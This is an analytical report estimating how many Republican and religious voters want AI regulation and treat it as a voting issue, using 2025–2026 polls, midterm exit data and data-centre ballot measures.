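A survey comparing Republican legislators with Republican voters would not need to be large. With 150 state legislators and 400 voters, both chosen at random, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about nine points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between the White House, whose tests are voluntary, and the 62% of Republicans who want tests to be compulsory. Refusals would be a harder problem, because the legislators most willing to answer questions about AI may be those already working on it.

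Political spending is another, mixed indication of where donors stand. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI set up Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million to deter politicians from slowing AI down. But groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's side in the 2026 midterms, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Anthropic, an AI company, provided about $40 million of the pro-regulation network's money. Because spending on this scale comes from a few firms and wealthy people, it doesn't show what ordinary Republican donors think.

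Party positions in Congress may already be shifting. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging support from both parties for measures that include compulsory "kill switches" and bans on superintelligence. Roll-call votes on such bills would show how many Republican legislators side with Bannon and Moore against the president.

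## How many people these groups contain, and how many vote on AI

Republican legislators have little to fear from voters who want stricter AI rules unless those voters are numerous and AI affects how they vote. The size of these groups is fairly easy to check, because several large surveys measure party and religion every year. It is harder to establish how much AI affects their votes, since a person can want a law without ever choosing a candidate because of it.

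### The size of each group

The 2025 census of American religion by PRRI (2026) covers 40,000 members of Ipsos's probability panel and has a margin of error of ±0.7 points. The table uses PRRI's figures where they are available and marks estimates with "about".

| Group | Share of adults | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, without leaners | 31 | 100 |
| Republicans, with leaners | about 43 | – |
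| MAGA Republicans | about 19 | about 62 |
| Born-again Protestants, all races | about 25 | about 40 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 13 | 28 |
| Catholics | 22 | about 23 |
| White Catholics | 12 | 17 |
| People who attend services weekly | 26 | about 36 |

Of the roughly 270 million adults in the country, 13% is about 35 million people. The figure for leaners comes from Marquette's April 2026 poll, the MAGA share from surveys by *The Economist* and YouGov, and the share of born-again Protestants from Marquette's April and July polls. Pew's latest landscape study, which classifies people mainly by denomination, counts 23% of adults as evangelical. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* puts Catholics at 21%, one percentage point below PRRI's figure.

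The last column's figures for born-again Protestants and weekly attenders are rough because they are based on how people in Marquette's July poll said they would vote for the House. Those answers imply that about 45% of Republican voters attend services at least monthly, and about four in five of those attenders go weekly.

These groups overlap heavily. A white Catholic Republican who identifies as MAGA and goes to Mass every Sunday belongs in six of the eight rows, so adding the rows would count him six times.

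White evangelicals made up a larger share of voters than of adults in November 2026. Axios' *Religious “nones” shatter white evangelical dominance at the polls* (2026) reports that they were 17% of voters and that 82% of them backed Republican candidates for the House. If Republicans won about 45% of the national vote, white evangelicals cast roughly three in ten Republican votes. The voter poll's category, "evangelical or born-again Christians", can include white Catholics who call themselves born again, while PRRI counts only Protestants.

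### How far the groups have moved since 2020

Religious affiliation and practice among U.S. adults have barely changed in six years. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026), 71% of adults identified with a religion in 2020 and 70% in 2026. The share who attend services monthly went from 33% to 34%, and the share who call religion very important went from 45% to 44%. Baptist News Global reported that the share of Christians fell from 64% to 62% between 2020 and 2025. Respondents to Pew's annual surveys don't have to join a panel, and 30% of those invited took part in 2026.

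A steady average could hide large movements in opposite directions, so Pew Research Center's *Most Americans’ Religious Lives Haven’t Changed Much in Recent Years* (2026) compared the answers that the same 5,835 people gave in 2020 and 2025. It found that most people's religious lives had not changed much. The comparison counts only moves across a threshold, such as from attending monthly to attending less often, so someone who went from "seldom" to "never" does not count as having changed.

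By PRRI's count, white evangelical Protestants fell from 17% of adults in 2013 to 13% in 2024 and 2025, and the share of adults who attend services weekly fell from 31% in 2013 to 26% in 2025. Among adults aged about 18 to 22, 41% attend at least monthly, compared with 33% of all adults. Pew interviewed only 443 people of that age, and it found them no more religious than people of the same age in 2014. Some commentators have nonetheless taken the higher attendance as a revival among young conservatives.

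Party loyalties within these groups have changed far more than the groups' sizes. Between 2013 and 2025, white evangelicals fell from 17% to 13% of adults, but the share of them who were Republicans rose from 43% to 66%. White evangelical Republicans therefore grew from about 7.3% of all adults (17% × 43%) to 8.6% (13% × 66%). The share of Republicans who identify as MAGA has grown even faster since 2022.

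Opinions of the president can fall just as quickly. Approval of Trump among white evangelicals dropped from 78% in early 2025 to 58% before the midterms, according to Pew figures reported by Axios. Among Catholics it fell from 47% to 30%, according to The Dialog's *Exit polls show Catholic voters shift toward Democrats in 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Among Hispanic Protestants, a majority of whom had backed Trump in 2024, 31% viewed him favourably in PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), down from 51% in 2024. A poll of "evangelicals" will therefore cover much the same people in 2028 as in 2026, but a poll of "Trump supporters" may not.

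Estimates of white evangelicals' share of the electorate are less reliable than estimates of their share of adults. Axios compares 17% in 2026 with 23% in 2024, but the 2026 figure comes from preliminary voter polling and the 2024 figure from an exit poll. Early exit polls in 2024 had put the group at 27% (Baptist News Global's *How Trump and Harris fared with faith voters in 2024* (2024)). Because the two estimates for 2024 differ by four points, much of the six-point fall from 2024 to 2026 may be due to differences in method.

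### Where AI ranks among voting issues

Before the midterms, Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Among voters who preferred Republican candidates, it ranked twelfth.

| Very important to midterm vote | Republican supporters | Democratic supporters |
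|---|---|---|
| The economy | 82 | 88 |
| Immigration | 72 | 53 |
| Violent crime | 64 | 37 |
| Size and scope of the federal government | 57 | 35 |
| Abortion | 43 | 49 |
| Artificial intelligence | 34 | 54 |
| Environment and climate policy | 15 | 66 |

Among Republican supporters, 34% called AI very important, but that does not mean a third of them vote on it. Their percentages for all 16 issues add up to 734, so the average Republican supporter called about seven issues very important. Someone who gives AI that rating probably gives it to the economy and immigration too, and the ratings don't show which issue they would put first if these conflicted.

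A stricter question gives a much lower figure. In the survey Jain reported, only 6% of voters across both parties put AI among their two most important issues. If Republicans are less likely than Democrats to name AI, by the same ratio as in Pew's survey (34 to 44), about 5% of Republicans would put it in their top two.

White evangelicals have priorities other than AI. In PRRI's survey, 51% of them rated immigration among their top critical issues, about the same as the 52% of all Republicans. Neither PRRI nor Pew's election survey gives a figure for AI among churchgoers.

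### An estimate, step by step

To estimate how many people in a group might vote on AI, multiply three numbers:

voters on AI = group's share × share who want more regulation × share for whom AI is a leading issue

In July 2026, 37% of registered voters, or 370 of every 1,000, planned to vote Republican for the House (Pew Research Center's *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (2026)).

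Between 54% and 62% of Republicans want more regulation or say that government does too little, depending on the poll. That leaves 200 people in the low case and 229 in the high case. The low case then counts only the 5% who would name AI as one of their top two issues, which gives 10 people. The high case counts the 34% who call AI very important, which gives 78.

The next table repeats the calculation for three religious groups. It uses the Republican percentages for white evangelicals, because most of them are Republicans. Catholics and weekly attenders are more mixed politically, so their high case uses the figures for voters of all parties, 66% for regulation and 44% for importance. The percentages for all three groups are stand-ins, because no poll covered here gives the groups' own answers to these questions.

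| Group | People per 1,000 voters | Also want more regulation | Also treat AI as a leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican voters | 370 | 200–229 | 10–78 |
| White evangelicals | 130–170 | 70–105 | 4–36 |
| Catholics | 210–220 | 113–145 | 6–64 |
| People who attend services weekly | 260 | 140–172 | 7–76 |

The last step, asking whether AI is a leading issue, removes the most people in every row. Among Republican voters, the question about regulation removes between 38% and 46% of the group, and the last step then removes between 66% and 95% of those who remain. The last step also accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. The high estimate of the share who want regulation is only 1.15 times the low one, but the high estimate of the share of those people who consider AI a leading issue is about seven times the low one. A good question about priorities would therefore narrow the range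 a great deal, while another poll on whether Republicans want AI regulated would barely narrow it.

The multiplication assumes that Republicans who want more regulation are no more likely than other Republicans to treat AI as a leading issue. They probably are, since someone worried about AI has a reason both to want rules and to care about them. If every Republican who treated AI as a leading issue wanted more regulation, the range would be 19 to 126 people instead of 10 to 78. But some Republicans who treat AI as a leading issue want less regulation, so the true range lies between the two.

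### AI in the midterm elections

These estimates can be compared with a poll of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Associated Press, which had run its own voter survey in earlier elections, and several television networks jointly commissioned the poll from the research firm SSRS. SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters, and the margin of error for the full sample was ±0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

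Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) includes figures, posted by the journalist Tim Alberta, on how much each of five issues had mattered to people's vote. "AI & data centers" came last, with 56% calling it a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war and 73% for immigration enforcement. These percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

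The question also joined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre at the edge of town and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would both have said that "AI & data centers" mattered. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey in which people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Much of the 56% therefore probably reflects opinions about land, water and electricity.

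The published 56% covers voters of all parties. If the parties differed by 20 points, as they did in Pew's survey, and Republicans were 45% of voters, then about 45% of Republicans called the subject a crucial or major factor. The networks could publish the actual figure for Republicans, as well as figures for religious groups. If white evangelicals made up 17% of the 79,668 people who answered, they numbered about 13,500, and the margin of error for them would be about ±1.5 points, far smaller than in any AI poll of religious conservatives so far.

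Republicans who opposed data centres mostly voted Republican anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most self-identified Republicans opposed having one built in their area. When voters were asked to pick the most important issue, those backing Republicans put the economy first and immigration second (CBS News, 2026). Axios reported that white evangelicals also mostly voted Republican, with 82% supporting the party's House candidates, compared with 84% in 2024.

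The Republican share of the Catholic vote fell from 55% for Trump in 2024 to 49% for House candidates in 2026. Analysts quoted in an OSV News report carried by The Dialog suggested that this had to do with immigration enforcement and Trump's attacks on Pope Leo, and did not mention AI. The political scientist Ryan Burge told OSV News, a Catholic news service, that Catholics were "much more malleable than evangelicals". That makes Catholics the religious group most likely to respond to a new issue, although AI would have to compete with the other issues that influence their votes.

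Ballot measures let voters oppose data centres without opposing their party. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures that limited construction, in states from California to North Dakota, according to The Conversation. This is strong evidence of local opposition, though it was less widespread than the count suggests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban on data centres, but this does not affect its point about Ohio.

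The Conversation's researchers argue that the issue also hurt Republican candidates. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view.

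In March, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) forecast that AI would become a key issue and that opposition to data centres might divide the MAGA coalition. The first forecast was partly right, since more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor. But the Associated Press account of why Republicans lost, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026), concentrates on inflation, corruption and the wish for a Congress that would check Trump.

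### Why people overstate the effect of an issue

People tend to exaggerate when asked whether an issue will affect their vote. They can say yes to every issue on the list, and the question reminds them of a subject they may not have thought about for weeks. On election day nobody reads them the list, and many voters think mostly about prices and the president.

Voters also have to choose between whole candidates. A Republican voter who dislikes data centres may have to choose between a Republican candidate who supports them and a Democrat who opposes them but disagrees with the voter on immigration, abortion and taxes. In Pew's survey, 44% of Republican supporters said they disliked leaders backing data centres in their area, including 26% who disliked it a lot. If even half of that 26% had deserted their party over the issue, Republican support among white evangelicals would probably have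 fallen by more than two points.

That comparison is not entirely fair to the voters. The Conversation reported that many Republican candidates had moved away from unrestricted construction by election day, and a voter whose candidate opposed data centres had no reason to leave the party over the issue. Some people may also have stayed at home, and figures on how voters divided do not include them.

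People are also bad at identifying the causes of their own behaviour. A Republican who votes for the party every time may sincerely attribute this year's vote to whichever issue the interviewer mentions. Even the Institute for Family Studies' candidate experiment, which assigned positions on AI at random, relied on people's own accounts of what would change their vote.

In a better design, people choose between two candidates, each described by party, record on prices and immigration, and position on AI. Researchers vary each feature at random and estimate from the choices how much the AI position matters, so respondents don't have to explain their motives.

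Direct questions can also miss AI's effect on votes. Someone who blames a new data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell an exit pollster that they voted on the cost of living, even if a politician won their vote by promising to restrain data centres.

### An agreeable majority and a mobilised minority

Most Republicans tell pollsters that government should do more about AI, but the polls suggest they would do little if a legislator voted against AI safety measures or regulation. A smaller group whose members call offices, attend meetings and withhold votes is more useful to a campaign. Voters have come closer to that kind of activism on data centres, where they acted when a ballot measure gave them the chance.

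The data support fewer conclusions about churchgoers. Most of those Lifeway surveyed worried about AI's influence on Christianity, but no poll has shown that a majority want AI regulated. It is plausible that a large majority do, because so many churchgoers are Republicans and Republicans want more regulation. No poll has measured how many churchgoers would vote on AI, so the estimate of 7 to 76 weekly attenders per 1,000 voters assumes that they resemble other Americans.

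Republican enthusiasm for politics was low in 2026. In PRRI's survey, 31% of Republican voters were very excited about voting, compared with 46% of Democratic voters, and only 32% of Republicans called supporting Trump's agenda a critical issue.

A small minority has its best chance of influence in a Republican primary, where it makes up a larger share of the voters. The 10 to 78 people in the estimate would be between 3% and 21% of the party's own 370. The party label kept opponents of data centres voting Republican in November, but in a primary someone who cares about AI can choose between two Republicans without helping a Democrat.
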